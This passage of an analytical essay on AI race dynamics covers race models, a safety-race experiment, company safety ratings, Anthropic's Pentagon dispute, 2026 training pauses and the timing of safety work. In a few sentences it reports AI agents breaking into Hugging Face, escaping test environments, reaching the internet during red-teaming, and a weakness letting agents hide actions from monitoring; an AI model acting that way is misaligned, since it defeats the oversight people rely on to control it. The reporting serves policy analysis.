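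If the losers carry on building, both systems will eventually exist and either can fail, so it no longer matters who comes first. In the example, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.85 × 0.94), or about 20%, if the failures are independent. Even if the leader ignores the entrant and stays at 10%, the total is about 15%. To bring the total below 10%, the entrant would have to make the leader safer, cutting the leader's risk from 10% to less than 4.3%. In such a world, a careful company's own product only adds danger, and any good the company does comes through the research it shares, the example it sets or the laws it supports.

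Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race of this kind, where one company's catastrophe destroys everybody's stake. Companies choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each one bears only part of the danger it adds by going faster, and each also gains a better chance of a commercial prize. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

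| Companies | Length of this period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and fitted the model to them. The direction of the effect is more interesting than its size. Here he assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the whole increase comes from racing. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

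In Gan's model, fear of a shared catastrophe slows everyone down a little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the danger does not affect either side's decision, because if a rival's AI would destroy me as surely as my own, letting the rival go first does not protect me.

Gan finds some theoretical support for Brockman's idea of a neutral collaborator. If every company published its discoveries about AI capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But this works only if every company publishes everything without delay, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals who could read the results. OpenAI departed from that ideal when it withheld the methods behind o1.

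### What players do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) observed how people play a race game, rather than assuming that they calculate, as models do. Volunteers played in pairs, and each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the player forward 1 step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the greater the chance of a setback if that player won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

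The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% didn't choose Safe noticeably more often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of how much risk people like to take didn't predict their choices.

The finding in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. The opponent's choices had the clearest influence. In the fullest statistical model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher after the opponent had chosen it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who fell behind were more likely to take risks.

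The effect of falling behind is fragile, though. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Exploratory findings like this often fail to replicate.

More fundamentally, the experiment had no comparison group without competition, because every player had a rival. Reckless players also endangered only their own results, whereas a reckless AI developer endangers everyone, and people may behave differently when others would suffer.

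Still, the opponent's last move could influence players toward either Safe or Unsafe. Players were more likely to switch to Safe when the opponent had been playing Safe, which is what a careful entrant hopes for. But winners tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than losers. A careful company may set a good example and still lose, and a leader that pulls away from it has little reason to keep paying attention to what it does.

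### Are the careful companies safer?

The most widely cited comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Outside experts grade AI companies on areas such as how they assess risks, what they publish and how they are governed. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or slightly lower.

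These grades give the second premise only weak support. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded to be safer than the companies ahead of them, and they score highest, but by less than one letter grade over Google. xAI scores well below Google even though its founder told a jury that AI could kill us all, which suggests that a founder's fear of AI doesn't reliably produce a careful company.

In 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, at 35% and 33%, but gave Google DeepMind 20%, slightly less than Meta. So the size of the careful entrants' advantage over Google depends heavily on who is grading and what they count.

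Both organisations mostly grade documents, procedures and answers to questionnaires, which a company can improve without making its systems any safer. Neither measures the chance of a disaster. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found that no company had an explicit plan for controlling AI much cleverer than people. So the difference between a C+ and a C may mean very little for the danger that led the founders to start their companies. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found the institute, also led the first large funding round for Anthropic, one of the companies it grades.

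Accidents provide some evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was meant to be a safer alternative to Google. One incident can't establish an accident rate, and a company that runs more experiments with powerful agents will have more chances to fail. But even a careful company has to run those experiments to stay at the frontier.

We also can't infer the baseline from the index, because Google earned its grade after years of competing with OpenAI and Anthropic for staff, customers and reputation. Without them, it might have published less about safety, but it might also have been under less time pressure.

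### Did rivals copy the care or the speed?

Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and customers and employees then expect the same of the others. The best example is a written policy setting out in advance which dangerous abilities would require which safeguards. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies.

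The order fits the theory, but there were other causes. The research group that became METR had developed the idea and advised Anthropic on it. The British government had also asked the leading companies to describe their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably made it easier for the others to agree by showing that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business. It is harder to say whether METR and the British government could have found another company to go first.

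Safety ideas can also spread without slowing anyone down. Gan calculates that if safety research became 25% more productive for every company, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept developing AI at the same speed. But the companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, so the chance would fall only to 66%, which loses about a quarter of the improvement. He expects something similar from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

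The evidence that careful entrants sped up their rivals is more direct. DeepMind put more resources into language models after seeing GPT-3, and OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT because of the rumour about Anthropic. We know who reacted to whom in these cases, whereas for the safety policies we mostly know only their dates.

One company's carelessness could lead another to lower its standards. OpenAI was founded to improve on Google's standards, but in April 2025 it revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

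Competition between countries raises the same problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American rush could provoke it into racing.

### How the companies answer

Altman's main reply is that turning OpenAI into a profit-making business was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to his testimony as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Brockman told the jury that OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing power in 2017 and now spends $50 billion a year, which no charity could have supplied. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy added in her closing argument that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has roughly $200 billion in assets to help AGI turn out well, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

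This is a good answer to the charge that Altman stole a charity, but it gives less support to the original argument. A company that needs $50 billion a year has to stay close to the front of AI development to keep its investors and customers. In 2015 Altman wanted an alternative to a profit-driven company, but by his own account, the alternative couldn't keep up without becoming a profit-driven company itself.

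Amodei replies that leading AI companies can change what the others do. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said Anthropic had invested early in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and that other companies then started similar work. He welcomed this, although Anthropic lost any advantage it had in recruiting people who cared about the subject. If interpretability lets developers detect a deceptive model, users of all models could benefit. Academics and Google researchers were studying interpretability before Anthropic existed, so the company can claim to have sped up and expanded the work, but not to have caused all of it.

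Anthropic concedes in its constitution for Claude that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. This answers people who compare Anthropic with a world in which nobody builds the technology, because the company agrees that such a world would be different but denies that it was an available option.

The argument that it's better to build powerful AI carefully than to leave it to others doesn't account for the possibility of a world with one fewer competitor. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have kept some influence over the company that went on to release ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have had one fewer rival to race against. They would also have been working for Altman and strengthening his company. The founders knew him and had already tried to influence OpenAI from inside, so they had better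 information about that alternative than outsiders do. But they were also choosing between working for somebody else and running their own company.

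## When a careful developer refuses or slows down, does another take its place?

Williams stipulates that if George the chemist turns down a job in a weapons research laboratory, a keener colleague will take it. In 2026 two real developers held back, so we can look at what others did. In February, Anthropic refused to supply the American military on the military's terms. Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some training of their most powerful models.

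### The refusal and the replacement

The Pentagon started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. That September it insisted on having them for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The company called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights and said today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Neither limit was about human extinction, but the dispute is a good test of whether a frontier developer can prevent something by refusing to take part.

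In the last week of February 2026, the Pentagon offered terms that included some of Anthropic's own language on both subjects. Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside whenever it judged that necessary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). On Friday 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company. He added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

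Within hours, OpenAI announced it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits that the government had just refused to accept from Anthropic. But OpenAI had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, found it unclear how both could be true and suggested that the contract might simply refer to existing law and military policy.

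The next day OpenAI claimed that its deal had more safeguards than Anthropic's. It listed a third limit, on "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit systems, and said that its own security-cleared staff would work alongside the government's. But on weapons, Altman promised only "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg Government noted that this is close to what Pentagon policy already required and weaker than Anthropic's ban. OpenAI later revised the terms, so its first description is not a reliable account of the final agreement.

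The Pentagon had other choices too. xAI already had a deal to run its Grok chatbot on classified systems, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI on those systems from eight companies, including xAI and Google.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice in March because the Pentagon had labelled it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one label on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one.

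The law firm Steptoe explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The law in the California case covers only suppliers with bad motives, and neither court thought Anthropic had any. The appeals judges read the second law, from 2018, as covering any supplier whose product poses a risk, whatever the supplier's motives. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

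In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear its case. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

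The Pentagon's argument for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk deserves more attention than the label itself, because soldiers who rely on a supplier's software need to know that it will work in the middle of an operation. According to Steptoe, the government told the appeals court about researchers at one agency whose questions Claude would not answer, and about a possible operation that Anthropic said would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused a request during a mission. The majority held that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

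Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic describes, so at least one account is incomplete.

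Anthropic can answer part of the Pentagon's worry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the company had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The worry is still a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin struck down that order too.

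### What the refusal changed

If Anthropic had said yes in February, the Pentagon could have used Claude for any lawful purpose. It would probably also have bought from several of the same rivals, since it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies in July 2025. The refusal therefore removed one of several suppliers.

Even so, the switch took time. Hegseth allowed six months for Anthropic to hand over its work, and the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. By November, Michael said, the Pentagon was no longer using it for "war activities". We don't know how good the replacements are. If they are worse, the military may do less with AI, or do the same things with more mistakes.

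The effect on other companies' contracts is harder to judge. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before he signed, and many of his employees had signed an open letter backing Amodei, so OpenAI might have asked for similar limits anyway. But the dispute made it awkward for OpenAI to sign without any limits, and it may have made the Pentagon more eager to show it could reach an agreement with someone. Anthropic lost its own contract, but Altman asked the department to offer his terms to every AI company. If it did, the dispute led to slightly tighter limits in the other companies' contracts. Outsiders would need to see the contracts to know.

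Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American chart the day after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk, and Harris and Cho mention reports of people uninstalling ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Yet its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and in November it went public, valued at almost $2 trillion. Other companies have now seen a developer refuse the Pentagon and prosper, although one with slower growth or more government customers might not.

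Glover hoped that one scientist's refusal would make later ones easier, but the legal effect here could make them harder. If the appeals ruling stands, an agency can exclude a supplier because its product might decline a task, even if the supplier means no harm. Anthropic complains that the judges turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor. A company thinking of setting its own limits now has to consider the risk of exclusion. The California ruling helps such a company a little, because it protects the right to criticise the government in public, but under the Washington ruling the Pentagon can still stop buying.

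### Pauses in training

On 24 February, three days before Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version of its safety policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reserved the right to keep training so that no rival overtook its models, in the same week it accepted that a rival might take its military contract.

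By summer, some AI company employees wanted the industry to slow down together. They published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios also reports obstacles to a slowdown: roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on hopes for AI, and US companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

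Two developers did hold back, for short periods:

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Use of newly trained frontier models in research on their successors | 14 days for each model |

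OpenAI's pauses came after its agents escaped from test environments. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources into safety. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

The delay is only partial. Anthropic is still doing smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out. It is moving more than 100 additional technical staff into safety and security work. It has also postponed the general release of some advanced models, but it announced two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the essay, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

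### Who followed

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but the other two steps require the cooperation of others.

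Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators. Some other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

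The companies' next actions only partly matched their endorsements. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October. Google, whose Demis Hassabis had backed the general direction, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have trained them before September, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the appeal, but they did give customers new models to choose from while Anthropic was holding back some of its own.

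Governments did less. Six companies signed the White House accord at the end of September, but it is voluntary. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Hassabis supported the call. But eleven weeks after the September essay there were no new American laws, as Axios pointed out in an article in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

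Amodei asked for such laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). Companies would have to assess risks and submit to independent tests, and regulators could block the training or release of a dangerous model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, which partly answers Sacks's objection. It doesn't answer the argument in Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the public shouldn't leave such decisions to the industry. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and a leader has less to lose from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their present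 order.

Amodei also describes how the "race to the top" works in hiring. When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says the other companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. But his evidence is his own recollection, and thezvi worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think will please Anthropic. Even if a rival does become interested in a practice, that doesn't mean the rival will slow down.

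### Why the Pentagon found a substitute so quickly

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic quickly because it had money and several sellers had a finished product. It wanted a capable model for classified work and didn't much mind who made it. OpenAI and xAI needed only to sign a contract. Workers in most paid jobs and suppliers of most goods can be replaced in the same way, which is why George's refusal does so little.

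A developer takes longer to replace when what it withholds has no close substitute. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In May, with the dispute still in court, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations in collaboration with the government. If Anthropic had refused to share that model, officials could not have signed with a competitor the same evening, so refusing would have given Anthropic more influence.

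Training is different again, because nobody chooses a replacement. When Anthropic postpones its next model, no customer gives the work to Google. Google was already training its own models and needs only to carry on. A lone delay therefore changes the date on which the most advanced AI arrives only if the developer was in front, and only until the next one catches up:

**time gained = the delay or the developer's lead, whichever is shorter**

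If Anthropic was four weeks ahead of its nearest rival, its six-week delay puts the frontier back by four weeks. If it was already behind, the delay puts it back by nothing. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That sets rough limits on how much time different groups could gain, however long they waited:

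| Who slows down | Nearest developer that doesn't | Most time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | Another American company | A few months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | Six to twelve months |
| American and Chinese companies | Somebody much further behind | Probably more than a year |

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. By his figures, one company can't gain that much time by slowing down alone, and all the American companies together could barely gain a year unless they first increased their lead. That is one reason he also wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

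The rule is pessimistic in one respect, because rivals who copy the leader's discoveries will also slow down when there is less to copy. DeepSeek, for example, might have progressed more slowly without OpenAI's o1.

A pause can also do good regardless of what rivals do. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company then fixed, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes. No competitor would have made these repairs, and they remain even if a rival catches up and the time gained by pausing alone is lost.

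Those repairs also have limits. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

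### "We will if you will"

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. Suppose two companies value the outcomes as follows, in invented numbers:

| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 3 | 1 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

If we promise to slow down whatever the other company does, it gets 3 by slowing or 4 by racing, so it races and we get 1. If we promise to slow down only if it does, it gets 3 by slowing or 2 by racing, so it slows. The second promise commits us to less but works better, because it makes racing worse for the other company than slowing.

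For this to work, each company must be able to see what the other is doing. OpenAI couldn't do so in September. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it says that it paused "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. It has begun to publish a technical measure of how fast its models are improving, which it would normally keep secret, so that companies have something to compare. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step because these outsiders, working inside each company, could confirm that it was keeping its word.

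Anthropic's revised policy also makes pausing conditional, but on Anthropic's lead rather than on what its rivals do. If a rival slowed down, Anthropic might pause only once that rival had fallen well behind, so the rival has little reason to slow down first.

If two companies each promise to slow down only if the other does, both can race at full speed without breaking their promises, which they couldn't do if the promises were unconditional. With more companies, a single refusal releases all the others from their promises. If five developers all have to agree and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Companies that agree among themselves to develop products more slowly may also break competition law, and Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

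Within one country, a law would solve most of the problem of careful developers being replaced, because it binds reluctant companies as well as willing ones. It also lets a company accept stricter limits than it would set for itself. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, except for safety work. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

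A company can also call for a law because it expects Congress not to pass one, and go on selling in the meantime. The sacrifices it makes on its own are better evidence of how serious it is. Anthropic has accepted a delay of at least six weeks so far, and Amodei says he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January. If a competitor has moved ahead by then, he will have to decide whether to keep waiting alone.

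## Is work done early worth more than work done late?

A slower race would give safety researchers more time, but they would still have to decide what to do first. Someone worried about AI in 2014 could study how to make very capable systems safe, persuade others to study it later, or save money until the problem was easier to see. The best choice depended on when dangerous AI would arrive and how much other people would do before then.

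### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the trade-offs in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). His reason to wait is that we see a danger less clearly the further away it is, which he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may later learn that AI wasn't the biggest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that regulation mattered more. Ordinary AI researchers who hadn't yet entered the field when she began might also have solved her problem anyway. Ord says we could blame her for relying on luck more than she had to, though not for failing to know the future.

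He gives several reasons to start early. One is course setting. If a movement is training the wrong kind of specialist, it wastes less effort if it notices in its second year than in its twentieth. Another is self-improvement, since a person who gets a degree at the start of a career has more years to use it. An organisation also gains more by becoming efficient early, and particularly by becoming less likely to collapse.

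A third reason is growth. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can grow much faster, because some recruits go on to recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Compound growth takes a long time to reach that figure, as this table of hours gained from one early hour shows:

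| Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (investment) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 6.2 | 95 |

The hundredfold return takes about 25 years of growth at 20% a year. A movement also runs out of people who are easy to persuade, and Ord warns that growing too fast can change its values or make it fall apart.

The last reason is serial depth. Some research has to be done in sequence, however many people are available, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure of this point, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He gave a better example in a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove they were scrapping bombers,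 somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time.

He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it was hard to foresee which research would matter. Work that expanded the movement or improved its direction could be worth ten times as much. If he meant both guesses to be relative to an ordinary hour of later work, an hour of early recruiting could be worth more than a hundred hours of early research. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly general groundwork, followed by more specialist research in later decades. Money, political influence and committed people were worth accumulating in the meantime, because the movement could use them on whatever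 problem turned out to matter.

Ord made exceptions for some specialist research, which he thought might be needed early to find out whether the danger was real, to make the subject respectable among academics, or to give donors something concrete to support. But in each case he valued the research mainly for the later work it would make possible.

### Who can prepare for an early danger?

Ord relied on surveys in which experts expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, agreed that it was probably decades away but thought people should pay more attention to the chance that it would come sooner. If AI becomes dangerous in forty years, people who are now children can help prepare for it, but if it becomes dangerous in five, hardly anyone can help except those already working on the problem.

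His model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If it might take ten person-years or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it. Going from 1,000 person-years to 2,000 takes another 1,000, while going from 25,000 to 50,000 takes another 25,000. Each extra person-year in the second case therefore adds only a twenty-fifth as much. In general, the value of an extra person-year is proportional to

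**the chance of facing the problem ÷ the total work people will have done on it by then.**

Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives early, after 1,000 person-years of safety work, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, after 50,000. Then the values are:

- early case: 0.20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002
- late case: 0.80 ÷ 50,000 = 0.000016

Work aimed at the early case is worth 12.5 times as much as work aimed at the late case, even though the late case is four times as likely. Work aimed at the early case is worth more as long as that case has more than about a 2% chance of happening.

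The same calculation can include Ord's argument for growth. If a person-year of recruiting leads to ten person-years of work on the late case, it is worth 0.00016, slightly less than a person-year of research aimed at the early case. If it leads to a hundred, it is worth 0.0016, eight times as much as that research. With these numbers, recruiting for the late case is better only if each person-year of it leads to more than 12.5 person-years of work, so Ord and Cotton-Barratt can both be right about the value of early work.

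Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses about AI arriving soon (within twenty years) or later (in the fifty years after that). Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the late one, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplied together, these guesses imply that extra work on the early case was about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the late case.

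He also tried a second model, in which work attracts more work. If somebody adds 1% to all the work done so far on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on, because the field keeps growing in proportion. Later work then no longer dilutes an early contribution to the late case, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. His colleagues' median guess was that the late case had received three times as much work as the early one. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

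Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to the early case. His colleagues' guesses vary too widely to support a much stronger conclusion. In the first model, using the lowest answer to every question makes work on the early case an eighth as valuable as work on the late case, while using the highest answers makes it about 150 times as valuable.

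He points out that the result also depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. In the example above, if the value of extra work fell only with the square root of the total, the advantage of the early case would shrink from a factor of 12.5 to about 1.8. If returns didn't diminish at all, work on the late case would be four times as valuable. If we knew that alignment needed at least 10,000 person-years, an extra person-year on top of 1,000 would make no difference, like a purchase that Kagan's shopper knows won't trigger an order.

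### Is the leverage really in short timelines?

By 2026, many people in the field thought they should concentrate on the early case, which by then meant AI arriving within a year or two. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors call rough, questions this. It defines leverage as how much good a person could expect to do if AI arrived at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that timing is. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

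Their main point is that preventing AI from taking over is only as valuable as the future it saves:

**benefit = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover.**

Two contributors made separate guesses about the second term. One thought the future would be worth 29% more if AI arrived in 2035 instead of 2027, and the other said 54%. In 2027, a sudden leap in AI might leave a handful of people in control of nearly everything, whereas institutions would be better prepared by 2035. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035 because they thought authoritarian governments would be more likely to be in the lead by then.

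On these numbers, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. This correction is fairly small compared with Cotton-Barratt's factor of ten for the difference in total work, and it is very uncertain. The two contributors' estimates of how good the future would be if AI arrived in 2027 differed by a factor of nearly five, and they write that they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

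Forethought's argument about resources may matter more. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, it would end up with two to six times the resources it started with. More time would also make those resources easier to spend. A donor with tens of billions of dollars can't usefully spend it all in a year, because there aren't enough trained people and organisations to pay. Later, donors might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research.

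Growth helps the group as a whole but reduces how much each extra person adds. This is one reason experienced researchers and donors can sensibly plan for different AI arrival dates. Forethought thinks people who already know the field and can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI arrives soon, while donors have more if it arrives around 2035. It tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, plan for 2045.

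Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, so a company could adopt a new method quickly. This advantage may not last, because those connections will be much less useful if governments or Chinese companies take over the lead.

### When to spend the money

Money is easier to save for later than a researcher's time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* builds on economic models of a "patient philanthropist", who invests now to give more later. Waiting was attractive while the funds were growing quickly. The paper cites a rough estimate that effective altruist funding grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, reaching $46 billion.

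But money left over after a catastrophe is useless. Cook and Corlouer (2022), who built the model described on that page, tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, depending partly on when they expect AGI. A fund that earns 5% a year can spend about that much indefinitely, but it would lose half its capital in about two years if it spent 35% a year.

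A donor also has to consider what other donors are doing. If they are all saving for 2035, she may be the only one paying for research now, and her money has a larger effect. If they are all rushing to spend, she may do more good by saving some of her money.

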